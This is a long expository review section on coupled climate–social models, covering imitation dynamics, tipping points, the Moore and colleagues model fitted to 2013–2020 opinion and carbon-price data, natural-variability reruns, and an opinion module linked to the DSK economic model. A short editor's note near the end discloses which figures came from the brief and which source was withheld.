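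In another set of runs, people saw warming as less harmful and the poor resented the rich more. Without homophily, the poor now copied the rich, who did not mitigate, and the forest died. With complete homophily, the poor ignored the rich and mitigated on their own, and in one such run forest cover settled at about 45%.

Homophily therefore stops persuasion in both directions, and whether that helps depends on which group would otherwise have persuaded the other. In the runs that varied group size, homophily made no difference when the rich made up less than about a tenth of the population, because they had too little influence on the poor. These findings qualify the 2021 result but don't overturn it, because the forest model's outcome is forest cover rather than peak temperature, and people in it react only to forest loss over the previous ten years. Finding out whether the 2021 conclusion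 also reverses would require running that model with the newer social settings.

### When faster learning backfires

Punnavajhala and colleagues gave each of five world regions its own copy of the equation. People imitate only others in their own region, but the regions share one climate. The modellers estimated initial support and the strength of norms from a survey covering 125 countries, the cost of mitigation from energy prices, and the cost of warming from estimates of economic damage.

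In the simulations, faster learning could raise or lower support for mitigation, because the learning rate κ multiplies everything else in the equation and so sets how fast opinion moves but not its direction. Suppose 5% of people mitigate and the gain from switching stays at −0.5 for 15 years. With κ = 0.05 the share falls to about 3.5%, and with κ = 0.2 it falls to about 1.2%. In Asia, where the gain from switching was already positive in the baseline runs, faster learning increased support. In Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where it wasn't, slower learning slowed the loss of support.

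Norms could also keep a region from mitigating if a large enough majority of its people were non-mitigators. This could happen even after renewable energy became cheaper than fossil fuels during the runs, when mitigating would save money.

The shared climate adds another complication. With strong norms, the modellers compared three learning rates:

| Learning rate (rescaled) | Peak warming |
|---|---|
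| 0.03 | about 2.8 °C |
| 0.1 | 2.5 °C |
| 0.3 | almost 3.1 °C |

With the fastest learning, support in Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa recovered before 2030 and slowed the warming. This made the problem seem less urgent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which delayed its response until after 2080. With the slowest learning, the regions moved more closely together but started too late. So the advice to speed up learning first can't be applied to a world of several regions without asking where learning speeds up and what people there already think.

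Using data makes the differences between regions more credible, but the temperatures are still not forecasts. Punnavajhala and colleagues adjusted four scaling factors until the model's emissions matched standard IPCC scenarios, with a middle one for the baseline, a low one for the best case and a high one for the worst. The model reproduces those paths because the researchers chose them as targets. They did not fit it to any record of how opinion had changed.

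### Tipping points and committed minorities

In the equation, a society without mitigators is stable until f exceeds β + δ. Beyond that point, even a tiny group of mitigators grows until it includes everyone. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues gave the climate a tipping point as well, by adding a sudden release of up to 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year once warming passed 2 °C or 3 °C. The release represents effects such as forest fires and oceans that can absorb no more carbon.

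Fast enough social learning kept warming below the threshold. In the worst cases, the climate tipped around 2060 with a threshold of 2 °C and around 2120 with a threshold of 3 °C. While norms were weak, neither they nor the cost of mitigation had much effect on tipping. When norms were very strong (δ = 3), climate tipping could trigger social tipping, because the jump in temperature pushed f above β + δ and the whole population moved to mitigation. Since f can't exceed 5 in this model, that is possible only if the net cost β is below 2. Even then, the population moves only after the climate has tipped, when earlier mitigation might have prevented the damage.

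*Tipping to Climate Action* leaves out payoffs. People in this model remember the last 25 opinions they heard and repeat the most common one. A committed minority, initially 10% of the population, always argues for climate action, whatever others say. Each extreme weather event adds 1.4 percentage points to this minority's share, about half of which fade within a year. If enough events come close together to push the minority above about 31%, everyone else permanently adopts its view.

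About 40% of the 10,000 runs crossed that threshold, most of them so late that temperatures in 2100 were about as high as in the runs that never did. The modellers chose their parameters to make about half the runs cross it, so the 40% isn't an estimate of how likely such a change is. Because the model includes random weather, which the original equation lacks, two societies with the same attitudes and the same average climate can end up very different if one of them has several disasters in quick succession.

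The change is permanent because nobody in the model is committed to the old opinion, so once everyone agrees, no one is left to bring it back. The modellers expect that adding a second committed minority, of climate change deniers, might make the change reversible.

### Are two opinions enough?

Most of these models allow only two opinions, although people's views range from hostile to devoted. In *When Simple is Enough*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested whether this matters by comparing two-opinion models with models that use a spectrum. They paired each of two kinds of social model with a climate model and with a forest model, which gave four comparisons.

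The first social model extends the imitation equation from 2 categories to 100, spaced evenly between no mitigation and full mitigation. The second, a Friedkin–Johnsen model, gives each person an opinion between −1 and 1. People move toward others' opinions, especially those close to their own, while their private starting view pulls them back. For the two-category version, the modellers rounded each opinion to −1 or 1 before passing the average to the climate or forest model.

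Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues measured the error as the area between the two resulting curves divided by the area under one of them. It was usually below 15%, and often below 10%. The two-category version did worst when people were very open to influence or when the forest changed very slowly. The researchers recommend the full spectrum in those cases, particularly near a tipping point, and describe two categories as a practical substitute elsewhere.

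That rule is sensible for exploring mechanisms, but 15% is a wide margin for warming. At 3 °C it is 0.45 °C, more than the gap between some of the outcomes these models are meant to compare. The error is also larger as a share of the warming still to come, because the calculation divides by total warming, which includes the 1 °C or so that happened before the social model started.

The design of the comparison may also partly explain the agreement. In the 100-category climate model, the cost and benefit of mitigating both rise linearly across the spectrum. Apart from the effect of conformity, one of the two extremes is therefore always the most attractive choice, and imitation gradually moves people out of the middle. A harder test would make moderate action the most attractive, as it might be for someone happy to insulate a house but not to give up flying. In the Friedkin–Johnsen comparison,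 people keep their exact opinions throughout, so it tests the effect of rounding the result, not the effect of limiting people to two views.

The researchers also changed one parameter at a time and didn't include social networks. They note that their measure could miss differences in extremes and short-lived swings. Two categories are probably enough to study when a majority will form, but are less suitable for studying whether a society will split into hostile camps.

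### One number for opinion, behaviour and emissions

Using x for three different quantities is a more serious simplification than the number of categories. It stands for the share of people who favour action, the share who act, and the proportion by which emissions fall below the baseline. In reality, voters can support a carbon tax for years before a government passes one, and power stations keep running for decades after that.

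*Tipping to Climate Action* has the clearest example of what goes wrong. It calculates emissions as a mixture of the IPCC's best and worst scenarios, weighted by how often people voice support for action. In one run, opinion tips around 2090. Emissions then fall in a single one-day time step from about 100 billion tonnes of CO2 a year to about −11 billion, meaning that people remove more than they emit.

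The starting value of x has the same problem. Bury and colleagues began with 5%. Punnavajhala and colleagues used a survey that gave 54% to 76%, depending on the region, because it asked whether people would give up some of their income to fight global warming. Both figures could be right, since the first is the share of people who have stopped emitting and the second is the share who say they would pay. But the equation takes only one starting value, and the choice determines whether norms are an obstacle or a help at first. Punnavajhala and colleagues multiplied the survey figures by one of their fitted scaling factors, which makes emissions match a scenario but doesn't explain the gap between what people say and what they do.

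Separating opinion from behaviour can change the results noticeably. *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model* (Satheesh Kumar, Bauch and Anand, 2025) models people who either believe or reject rumours that deny climate change, with a separate assumption about what they then do about their emissions. It finds that global temperature could be 0.5 °C higher if those who rejected the rumours did nothing to mitigate. The exact figure depends on the model's other assumptions, but the imitation equation can't represent this case, because everyone in it who is persuaded stops emitting at once.

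## Simulations constrained by past opinion and carbon prices

In the imitation equation, a single number stands for what people think, what they do and how much they emit. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that represents these separately and puts a political system between public opinion and emissions. Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, led the work with a team that included several members of the group behind the Climate Social Model.

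The group also ran parts of the model over a past period and compared the output with what had happened, a test called a hindcast. Neither the parameter sweep nor the original imitation model had such a check on its social half. The hindcast gave the group a reason to treat some settings as more believable than others, and so some basis for estimating which futures are more likely. The strength of those estimates depends on how informative the historical data are.

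### Six components

The model has six components, and each passes its results to others:

- Cognition turns temperature into perceived evidence that the climate is changing.
- Opinion tracks how many people support or oppose climate policy.
- Adoption tracks how many people have taken up climate-friendly behaviour.
- Policy turns opinion into a carbon price, which can be negative (a subsidy).
- Emissions calculates how far policy and behaviour push emissions below a path without any climate policy.
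- Climate turns emissions into global average temperature.

On the path without policy, warming reaches 3.9 °C by 2100. The climate component is deliberately simple. Moore describes it as moving carbon between the atmosphere and two layers of ocean, and heat between the atmosphere and the ocean.

As Moore explained on UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast*, political processes set the carbon price in the model, so the price may be far too low or arrive far too late. DICE, by contrast, has a planner who chooses the best policy.

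Several feedbacks join the components. Moore counts eight, while Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success* groups them into seven:

| Feedback | How it works | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People notice warming and support climate policy, which lowers emissions. | Balancing |
| Social conformity | People move toward the views and habits of those around them, so a popular view becomes more popular. | Reinforcing |
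| Credibility | Supporters who make costly changes in their own lives persuade others more easily. | Reinforcing |
| Expressive force of law | A new law signals what society approves of, which raises support for more laws of the same kind. | Reinforcing |
| Political interest | A policy creates groups that lobby for more of it, or provokes groups that lobby against it. | Either |
| Learning by doing | Installing a technology makes it cheaper, so people install more of it. | Reinforcing |
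| Temperature and emissions | Warming slows economic growth, which lowers emissions. | Balancing |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Engineers and economists have measured learning by doing for many energy technologies. For the last feedback, Skeptical Science cites an estimate of about 3% lower emissions for each degree of warming, after allowing for the extra energy people use for cooling. The group had mainly case studies and legal theory for the effect of law on opinion.

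A law may even reduce public support for the policy it enacts. Moore agreed on the UVA Law podcast that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 US Supreme Court decision on abortion, may have moved opinion against the ruling. To account for this uncertainty, the group varied the strength of the feedback from laws to opinion between runs, setting it to zero in some. The runs therefore cover the possibility that laws have no effect on opinion, but not that they cause a backlash.

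### How opinion becomes policy

The delay between public support and policy comes from a setting called status quo bias, the extra majority that political institutions need before policy changes. *Climate variability introduces uncertainty into future emissions pathways* (Larson, Keys and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the model, explains that policy responds slowly until the majority is large enough for it to adjust properly.

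Suppose institutions need supporters to outnumber opponents by 30 percentage points. With 60% in favour and 35% against, the carbon price barely moves. If 5% of the population then switches from opposition to support, the gap grows to 35 points and the price starts to climb. This small change in opinion has a large effect on policy, although a change of the same size a few years earlier had almost none.

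Emissions respond with a further delay. A higher carbon price leads to cuts that persist and gradually fade as people replace power stations, vehicles and other equipment. Emissions therefore don't collapse in a single day, as they do in *Tipping to Climate Action*.

In Resources' *Fitting behavior and politics into climate models with Fran Moore*, another podcast interview, Moore said that the status quo bias setting could stand for institutional inertia and for many ideas from political economy. A single number may be enough to represent the total delay, but a country where an oil company blocks a carbon tax could have the same status quo bias as one where parliament is merely slow, even though very different events would change it in each country. The model therefore can't be used to work out which political reform would help.

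### How people can miss the warming

Moore told UVA Law that if people in the model compare each year with a fixed point in the past and judge the difference fairly, practically everyone supports climate policy right away, because the evidence of warming is so strong. Two settings in the cognition component can prevent this.

One is the shifting baseline, an optional setting in which people compare this year's temperature with a weighted average of the previous eight years. This hides most of the warming. If the world warms by 0.2 °C per decade and all eight years count equally, a year on the trend is only roughly 0.09 °C warmer than the average, but well over 1 °C warmer than a nineteenth-century baseline.

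Natural variation can easily exceed 0.09 °C. If global temperature typically strays from its trend by 0.1 °C, and each year varies independently, then about one year in five is colder than the recent average. In a place where the typical variation is 0.5 °C, more than two years in five are colder, so people there experience nearly as many "cold" years as "warm" ones despite steady warming.

The other setting is biased assimilation, which makes supporters of climate policy overweight warm years and opponents overweight cold ones. If four years are each 0.2 °C warmer than the recent average and one is 0.1 °C colder, they add up to 0.7 °C of evidence for warming when given equal weight. An opponent who counts the warm years at a quarter of their value and the cold year at double gets zero.

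Together, shifting baselines and biased assimilation can cancel the effect of warming on opinion and keep opposition going for decades, but each is much weaker alone. Opponents have hardly any cold years to seize on if the baseline is fixed. If it shifts but there is no biased assimilation, warm years still outnumber cold ones, and opinion should slowly follow. Moore told Resources that the effect of weather on opinion isn't well established, and the field evidence on each of these mechanisms is mixed.

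The shifting baseline works much like the memory equation in the Climate Social Model, but in the newer model two people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same summer.

### Fitting the model to 2013–2020

The group had no direct measurements of most social parameters, so it looked for combinations of values that reproduced recent history. It drew values for nine parameters, started the model with the opinion and carbon prices of 2013 in nine rich countries, and ran it forward to 2020. It did this 20,000 times and weighted each combination by how closely the results matched the record. Later runs used combinations with higher weights more often.

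The opinion data came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Across ten countries with comparable surveys, the median share of people who called climate change a major threat to their country rose from 55% in 2013 to 76% in 2020, according to Pew's *Many globally are as concerned about climate change as about the spread of infectious diseases* (2020). In France, the share rose from 54% to 83%. In nearly every country, though, the share did not change significantly between 2018 and 2020.

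Pew asked about the threat of climate change, but the model requires an estimate of how many people support climate policy. Someone can worry about floods and still oppose a fuel tax, as many French voters presumably did in 2018. If more people are concerned about climate change than support climate policy, the model starts with too many supporters, and the slow rise in carbon prices then looks like the result of unresponsive institutions.

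The price data have a similar gap, because they include only explicit carbon prices, meaning carbon taxes and the cost of permits in emissions trading schemes. In an interview with Roberts, *Fran Moore on how to represent social change in climate models*, Moore said that the group would have liked to include fuel economy standards, renewable energy requirements and other rules, converted into an equivalent price, but nobody had calculated one. Moore argued that the rate of change matters more than the level, which is a reasonable defence if taxes and regulations became stricter at the same pace. If governments responded to public concern mainly with subsidies and standards, because these are easier to pass than taxes, the data would understate how quickly policy responded.

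The group used evidence from Sweden, which has taxed carbon since the early 1990s, to fit two more parameters that describe how emissions respond to a carbon price. Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Sweden with a "synthetic" Sweden, a weighted average of similar countries. After Sweden introduced the carbon tax and extended value-added tax to transport fuel, its transport emissions fell by almost 11% relative to the synthetic Sweden, and the carbon tax accounted for most of the fall. *An efficient way to reduce emissions* (2019), a summary from the American Economic Association, puts the average effect of the carbon tax alone at 6.3% between 1990 and 2005.

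Sweden is a sensible choice because few countries have taxed carbon for so long. But the estimate covers only drivers in one small country, while the model has to represent how power stations, factories and farms across the world respond. The estimate also dates from a period when drivers had few alternatives to petrol. Andersson told the AEA that a carbon tax could work better today because there are more low-carbon substitutes, and that the response would differ between countries. The fit could therefore understate how effective carbon prices now are.

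Another eleven parameters were not part of either fit. For these, the group relied on ranges, some of them informed by published research.

### How good was the fit?

To test the first fit, the group left out one year of data at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the missing year. The average error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for opinion.

Pew's ten-country median rose by 21 points in seven years, or 3 points a year, so an error of 5.4 points equals almost two years of change. An error that size is small enough to rule out settings under which opinion would have collapsed or become unanimous by 2020, but too large to distinguish a public that is moving steadily from one that has begun to slow down.

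The test is also easier than a real forecast. When the missing year is in the middle of the period, the model has data from both sides of it, and linear interpolation between the neighbouring years might do just as well. A harder test would be to fit the model to the first four years and predict the last four, though even that would cover only a small part of the time to 2100.

Moore told Roberts that over this short period the model seemed to be "not going completely crazy", and that the data could constrain some of the parameters but not all of them. Moore also warned that energy models fitted to reproduce the past exactly may rule out rapid changes that haven't happened yet. The group had built its model to allow such changes.

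### What the 100,000 runs produced

The group then ran the model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100 with randomly drawn parameters (a Monte Carlo ensemble). They sorted the runs into five clusters by their policy and emissions paths. Warming ranged from 1.8 °C in the coolest cluster to 3.6 °C in the hottest, and 28% of the runs stayed below 2 °C.

The largest cluster, which the group called the modal path, contained 48% of the runs and had 2.3 °C of warming. In these runs, climate policy became much stricter over two decades, and emissions peaked in the 2030s and reached zero around 2080. According to Moore, more than 90% of all the simulations ended with warming between 1.8 °C and 3.0 °C.

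Most runs therefore warm much less than the 3.9 °C of the path without policy. Part of the reason is the starting point. The Pew data gave the model a public in which 71% already supported climate policy. From there, as Moore explained to UVA Law, a hot outcome needs something to stop that support from turning into lower emissions. There are several ways this can happen:

- People mix mainly with others who agree with them, so support stops spreading.
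- Political institutions don't respond to the majority.
- Shifting baselines and biased assimilation hide the warming from those who aren't yet convinced.
- Clean technology stays expensive, so even a strict policy achieves little.

These obstacles correspond closely to the parameters that mattered most across the ensemble, which Moore listed as status quo bias, the speed at which opinions spread, the effectiveness and future cost of clean technology, and biases in how people perceive the weather. Technology differs from the others because ineffective or expensive technology can lead to a hot world even when the public is willing and the government is responsive. A model of opinion alone would miss this case.

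Moore finds it notable that emissions on the modal path in 2030 and 2050 resemble what countries had pledged under the Paris Agreement, since the group didn't use the pledges to build or fit the model. The resemblance is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the model, because the pledges came from governments facing the same voters whose opinions went into it, and countries may not keep them. Opinion and policy since 2020 provide a better test.

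### Tipping points before and after fitting

The group looked for tipping points and found them. In one set of runs, the deciding factor was whether supporters of climate policy were willing to change their own lives. Moore gives the example of eating less meat, which has little direct effect on emissions even if everyone does it. But someone who gives up meat may be more convincing when arguing for a carbon tax. The people they persuade then persuade others, policy becomes stricter, technology gets cheaper, and emissions fall further than they could have through changes in diet alone.

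The group chose the settings for these demonstrations to make the model tip. The results show that the mechanism can work if several feedbacks are strong at once, but not that the feedbacks are that strong in reality.

This kind of cascade was uncommon after the fitting. Moore told both Resources and UVA Law that individual behaviour rarely decided the outcome once the settings were more realistic. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that personal choices are likely to tip society toward climate action. But the data don't rule this out, because eight years without a cascade is weak evidence against an event that might happen once in a century.

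The results also depend on which feedbacks the model includes. Moore told Roberts that the group had built the model "to be tippy" and had paid less attention to feedbacks that might slow things down. For example, the model leaves out the public's reaction to rapidly rising energy prices, so a government with enough support can keep raising the carbon price without losing support as bills go up. Moore told UVA Law that adding this backlash would definitely change the results.

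The model also omits a feedback that the group discussed and that could make a bad situation worse. Climate damage might leave governments with less money and less willingness to cooperate, so they would spend what they had on flood defences instead of cutting emissions. More warming would then lead to less mitigation, the opposite of the perception feedback. Moore expected that including this could split the runs into two sets, with some societies escaping the cycle and others getting stuck in it.

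### A different starting point and more natural variation

Larson and colleagues reran the model in 2026 to find out how much natural swings in temperature affect emissions. Estimates of support for climate policy around the world vary a lot, so they also replaced the fixed starting value of 71% with values drawn from a distribution centred on 50%. Some runs now begin with a majority in favour and others with a majority against.

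The median run reached net zero in 2087, compared with about 2080 on the original modal path. We can't attribute this difference to the lower starting support, because the 2087 figure describes all the runs and the 2080 figure describes a single cluster. But the lower support probably had some effect, given how the model treats majorities.

For the main experiment, Larson and colleagues generated random temperature swings with the same rhythm as 1,500 years of reconstructed climate before industrialisation. They then selected the tenth of runs in which natural variation made 2025–2034 warmest and the tenth in which it made those years coolest. The world reached net zero about three years earlier than in the median run after a warm decade, and about three years later after a cool one.

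Weather affects emissions in these runs by changing public support for climate policy. Support rises or falls within a few years and returns to a similar level by about 2040. By then, the warm runs have stricter policy and cheaper technology, and the cool runs stay behind from then on, even though support no longer differs much.

Stronger and longer swings had larger effects, and cold spells delayed net zero by up to two years more than equally large warm spells advanced it. According to Larson and colleagues, this is partly because support in the model tends to rise anyway as the world warms, so a warm spell can raise it only a little further, while a cold spell can still lower it a lot.

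A three-year delay would add little warming. If the whole decline in emissions happened three years later, the world would emit roughly an extra 120 billion tonnes of CO2 at today's rate. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, so the delay would add about 0.05 °C. The difference between the original model's coolest and hottest clusters is more than thirty times as large.

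A volcanic eruption had a bigger effect. Larson and colleagues shifted simulated temperatures from the last thousand years so that the cooling from the 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, began in 2030. Land temperatures fell by up to about 1 °C. Support for climate policy dropped sharply and took about five years to recover, and the world reached net zero nearly ten years later than in the runs without eruptions.

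The ten years cannot all be attributed to Tambora, because the same temperature record contained other eruptions in 2023, 2046 and 2098. The 2098 eruption came too late to matter much, but the other two also lowered support. The runs with and without eruptions also took their natural variation from different versions of the climate model. A cleaner comparison would use the same record with and without the 2030 eruption.

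For their experiments on local weather, Larson and colleagues drew temperature records from individual places on land. Runs with more variable temperatures cut emissions more slowly, and many of the most variable ones didn't reach net zero by 2100. A further difficulty is that the model has one public for the entire world, so each run treats one place's weather as if everyone on Earth had experienced it. In reality, a cold year in Canada may coincide with a hot one in Spain, and some of the effects on global policy would cancel out. A large eruption is different because it cools much of the world at once.

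Larson and colleagues describe these results as "mechanistic illustrations" that indicate the direction and rough size of an effect, not as forecasts. The model responds only to temperature, for instance, and not to floods, fires or storms. They advise protecting climate policy from short-term swings in the weather, which seems sensible whether a cold decade causes a delay of three years or one.

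### What eight years can tell us about eighty

The fit uses two short records, one of opinion and one of carbon prices, and both changed gradually. Each run begins with the actual values for 2013, so each record mainly provides a slope, and two slopes can't determine nine parameters.

Opinion might have risen slowly for many different reasons. People might hardly respond to the weather, or they might respond strongly but keep adjusting their idea of normal. Supporters and opponents might also rarely talk to each other. The available data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, which statisticians call a problem of identifiability. The group's method keeps all the combinations that fit instead of choosing one, but these combinations may have very different consequences later in the century.

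Status quo bias, for example, might mean that carbon prices rise quickly only after support passes some threshold. Pew's figures crossed 65% between 2013 and 2020, so a threshold there might have left a trace in the price data. A threshold of 85% would have left no trace, so a society just below it could have the same record up to 2020 as a society that will never act.

The recent pause in the rise of concern raises the same problem. Concern would be unanimous by 2028 if it rose from 76% at the average rate of 3 points a year, and would stay at 76% indefinitely if the flat stretch from 2018 to 2020 continued. Neither is very plausible, but data from this period provide little basis for choosing between them or for predicting a decline.

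The period also contained only a small part of the warming that the model is meant to cover. Nobody has observed how voters react to 2.5 °C of warming, or to a carbon price several times higher than today's, so the projection for those conditions depends on the equations the group chose. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the Coupled Climate-Social System*, an April 2026 conference paper, instead uses the Receive-Accept-Sample model from political science for the opinion component. In that model, people take in political messages, accept those that fit their existing outlook, and answer surveys with whatever comes to mind.

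Data from more countries would help more than a slightly longer record of the same ones. A country where opinion fell, or where a government repealed a carbon tax, would add information missing from the current nine, which moved gradually in one direction. Moore told Resources that the group would have liked such data on opinion, policy and behaviour, but that it didn't exist.

### Can the shares be read as probabilities?

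The results could be read as a 48% chance of the modal path and a 28% chance of staying below 2 °C. Moore wants models to provide this kind of information. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know whether 4 °C is a serious possibility or a remote one. Ordinary emissions scenarios come without probabilities, but the engineer still has to choose a height.

But as in the parameter sweep, the results depend partly on which parameter values the modellers allowed. Suppose the world gets hot whenever a parameter is above 0.8. If the modellers draw it evenly from between 0 and 1, 20% of the runs will be hot, compared with 60% if they draw it from between 0 and 2. Eleven parameters were not fitted, and the data constrained others only loosely, so the choice of ranges could change the share of runs in each cluster without any new evidence.

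The shares also depend on the model's other assumptions. They exclude backlash against energy prices and loss of cooperation as damage mounts, both of which would probably lead to more warming. They also exclude large-scale removal of CO2 from the air, which would lead to less. As Moore acknowledges, they leave out uncertainty about the physical climate, which would widen the range in both directions.

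On the Resources podcast, Moore was almost certain that the same analysis done 10 or 15 years earlier would have projected substantially more warming, because opinion and carbon prices have changed so much since. It is reasonable for a forecast to change when new evidence arrives. But if the earlier version had given today's modal path a very low probability, its range would have been too narrow, and the current range could be too narrow for the same reason. Nobody has run the earlier version, so we don't know what probability it would have given that path.

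The shares depend on the model's assumptions. If the model includes the feedbacks that matter, its ranges are reasonable and the patterns of 2013–2020 continue, about half of the possible futures look like the modal path. This supports planning the sea wall mainly for 2 °C to 3 °C while keeping the option of building higher, but it doesn't support treating the risk of 3.6 °C as precisely known.

---

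*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S1. According to the researcher's note, the tool barred this article, including copies at other addresses, and I saw no decision clearing it. The parameter counts, the 20,000 runs, the two leave-one-out errors and the 28% figure come from your brief, and I have not checked them against the paper. Without S1, I also left out the full five-cluster table and the list of parameters the data constrained. I can add both if you clear the copy.

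## Opinion agents joined to a macroeconomic model

The model by Moore and colleagues doesn't simulate an economy, so a government in it can raise the carbon price for decades without causing unemployment. *Opinion dynamics meet agent-based climate economics* (Lackner, Fierro and Mellacher, 2025) connects 24,603 simulated households in 26 EU countries to DSK, a simulation of firms, banks, energy and climate in which a carbon tax can cause mass unemployment. This is the closest precedent for attaching an opinion module to a macroeconomic model.

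Lackner and colleagues compared 133 ways of taxing carbon and spending the revenue. Taxes high enough to work lost support at first and regained it later, as unemployment fell and the fossil fuel industry lost its lobbying power. But households' opinions can't change the tax they are reacting to, because it follows a preset schedule. We therefore can't use the results to tell whether a government would stay in office long enough to see support recover.

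### How a carbon tax costs jobs in DSK

DSK stands for "Dystopian Schumpeter meeting Keynes", after two economists known for their work on innovation and slumps in demand, respectively. It is an agent-based model, so it simulates many firms, each following its own rules, instead of solving for the best outcome for the whole economy. Some firms make machines, and others use them to make consumer goods. Banks lend to firms, a government taxes and spends, and a single company supplies all the energy.

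The energy company can build green plants, which cost money to build but nothing to run, or fossil plants, which cost nothing to build but incur fuel costs and a carbon tax. When it needs more capacity, it compares the cost of building green plants with several years of fuel and tax bills for fossil plants and picks the cheaper option, so a high enough tax leads it to build green plants.

In the meantime, the tax makes all energy more expensive, because the most expensive plant in use sets the price. Firms pass the extra cost on to customers. Wages then buy less, households spend less, and firms cut production and lay off workers. Once green plants can meet all demand, energy becomes cheap again and employment recovers. The tax therefore hurts the economy before it helps, even without any effect from people's opinions.

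DSK probably overestimates the damage from a carbon tax on its own. Unless the government returns the revenue, the money drops out of circulation, so the tax also sharply reduces public borrowing during a slump. Some of the unemployment in those runs may come from that reduction, which a real government could avoid while keeping the tax.

### From one economy to 24,603 households

Each year, DSK passes four numbers to the opinion module: the change in the unemployment rate, the rise in global temperature, and the fossil and green shares of the energy company's capacity. The EU produces a modest share of the world's emissions, and the modellers set emissions from everywhere else in advance. A European carbon tax therefore hardly affects the temperature that households notice and influences their opinions mainly through jobs and lobbying.

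DSK treats all households as one, so the opinion module has to select which individuals lose their jobs. Every year, it swaps 7% of employed people with unemployed people to represent normal turnover. If the unemployment rate has risen by two percentage points, the module then selects another 2% of all households at random and makes them unemployed.

Each household has one of three opinions: opposition to climate policy (1), neutrality (2) or support (3). It also has links to about four others in the same country and talks to one of them each year. Four influences add up to a score:

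| Channel | What it adds to the score | Fitted value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | ν if the household is unemployed, otherwise 0 | ν = −0.145 | −0.608 to 0.326 |
| Climate perception | η × perceived warming in °C | η = 0.255 | 0.152 to 0.361 |
| Lobbying | −λ if a fossil industry message arrives, +λ if a green industry message arrives | λ = 0.019 | −0.032 to 0.081 |
| Social influence | +F if the contact is more supportive, −F if less supportive, 0 if they agree | F = 0.127 | −0.004 to 0.246 |

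The size of a household's score is the probability that it moves one step that year, toward support if the score is positive and toward opposition if it is negative. No household can go from opposition to support in a single year.

Whether a backlash against climate policy can happen in the model depends heavily on the baseline households use to perceive warming, which is set by a switch. With the shifting baseline off, households compare the temperature with a fixed point in the past. At 1.2 °C of warming, this adds 0.31 to every score. The other channels together could subtract only 0.29, so nobody would ever turn against climate policy. With the shifting baseline on, households compare the temperature with recent years, much as in the model by Moore and colleagues. At 0.2 °C of warming per decade, this adds only 0.02, which the other channels can outweigh.

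With the shifting baseline, a neutral household that has a job, receives a message from the fossil industry and talks to an opponent has a score of 0.02 − 0.019 − 0.127, or about −0.12. This gives it a 12% chance of becoming an opponent that year. If the same household had lost its job, the chance would be 27%.

### Lobbying that follows the money

The lobbying channel is the most original part of the design. The energy industry spends a constant total on influencing the public, and the fossil and green sides divide this total in proportion to the capacity they own. If 80% of capacity is fossil, 80% of households receive a fossil message and 20% receive a green one. Some households receive both messages and some receive neither. A carbon tax that replaces fossil plants with green ones therefore also shifts lobbying money from the fossil side to the green side.

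On average, lobbying adds λ × (green share − fossil share) to a household's score. This is −0.019 in an all-fossil system and +0.019 in an all-green one, so the complete transition changes a household's yearly chance of moving by less than four percentage points. The effect is small, but it applies to every household every year, and the people whom lobbying persuades go on to persuade others.

Tying influence to assets is a simple way to make political power endogenous. But it rules out a threatened industry spending more on lobbying as it shrinks. The model also treats lobbying purely as advertising. An industry that persuaded ministers instead of voters would have no effect, since the model's ministers don't make decisions.

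### Who counts as a supporter

The opinion data come from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular public opinion survey. Each simulated household corresponds to one respondent to the 2019 survey. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change from 1 to 10, and Lackner and colleagues used the rating as a stand-in for support for climate policy. They counted ratings up to 5 as opposition, 6 to 9 as neutrality and only 10 as support.

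They deliberately counted only the highest answer. Respondents may exaggerate their concern because they think others expect it, and this high bar should exclude many of them. But the question is still about the problem rather than the policy, so it has the same weakness as the Pew question that Moore and colleagues used.

As a check, Lackner and colleagues lowered both thresholds, counting 9 and 10 as support and only answers up to 4 as opposition, and refitted the model. The same policy still ranked first, and strict taxes still produced more opponents than weak taxes in the first years. But the initial jump in the number of opponents disappeared, so the most visible sign of a backlash in the main results depends partly on the cutoff between opposition and neutrality.

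### Fitting four numbers to nine years

The four strengths in the table (ν, η, λ and F) are the model's free parameters. To estimate them, Lackner and colleagues drew 50,000 random combinations and ran each from 2011 to 2019, using real unemployment, temperatures and renewable energy shares in place of DSK's output. They trained statistical algorithms on these runs to estimate the parameters from the resulting pattern of opinion, then applied the trained algorithms to the real surveys of 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019.

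They tried eight algorithms and kept a random forest, which averages many decision trees, because its estimates matched the surveys best. Its typical error for the EU as a whole was 1.6 percentage points. Assuming that opinion in each country never changed gave an error of 4.2 points, so the model captured much of the change in opinion.

The errors for individual countries were larger than the error for the EU as a whole, where overestimates in some countries cancel underestimates in others. The country errors were below 5 points in Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, among others, but 9 to 14 points in Slovakia, Cyprus, Latvia and Greece.

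The comparison also uses the same years as the fit, so it doesn't test the model's ability to predict. Four surveys with three opinion shares each give twelve numbers, but only eight are independent because the three shares always add up to 100%. That is little data for estimating four parameters and choosing between eight algorithms. The confidence intervals are wide as a result, and three of the four include zero. Only the climate channel clearly had an effect in the expected direction.

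Between 2013 and 2019, unemployment in the EU fell while temperatures and the share of renewable energy rose. In the model, all three changes should increase concern, so it is hard to tell from the surveys which one did. The surveys also include no case of a carbon tax causing mass unemployment, which the model has to simulate.

Lackner and colleagues' separate regression on 96,649 survey responses raises a problem for the job-loss channel. After accounting for other factors, they found that unemployed people were not significantly less concerned about climate change than others. But when they compared each country with itself over time, they found that concern was lower after periods of high national unemployment. People may worry about the economy whether or not they have lost their own job. In the model, however, unemployment directly affects only the unemployed, and others react only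 if they talk to someone whose opinion has changed.

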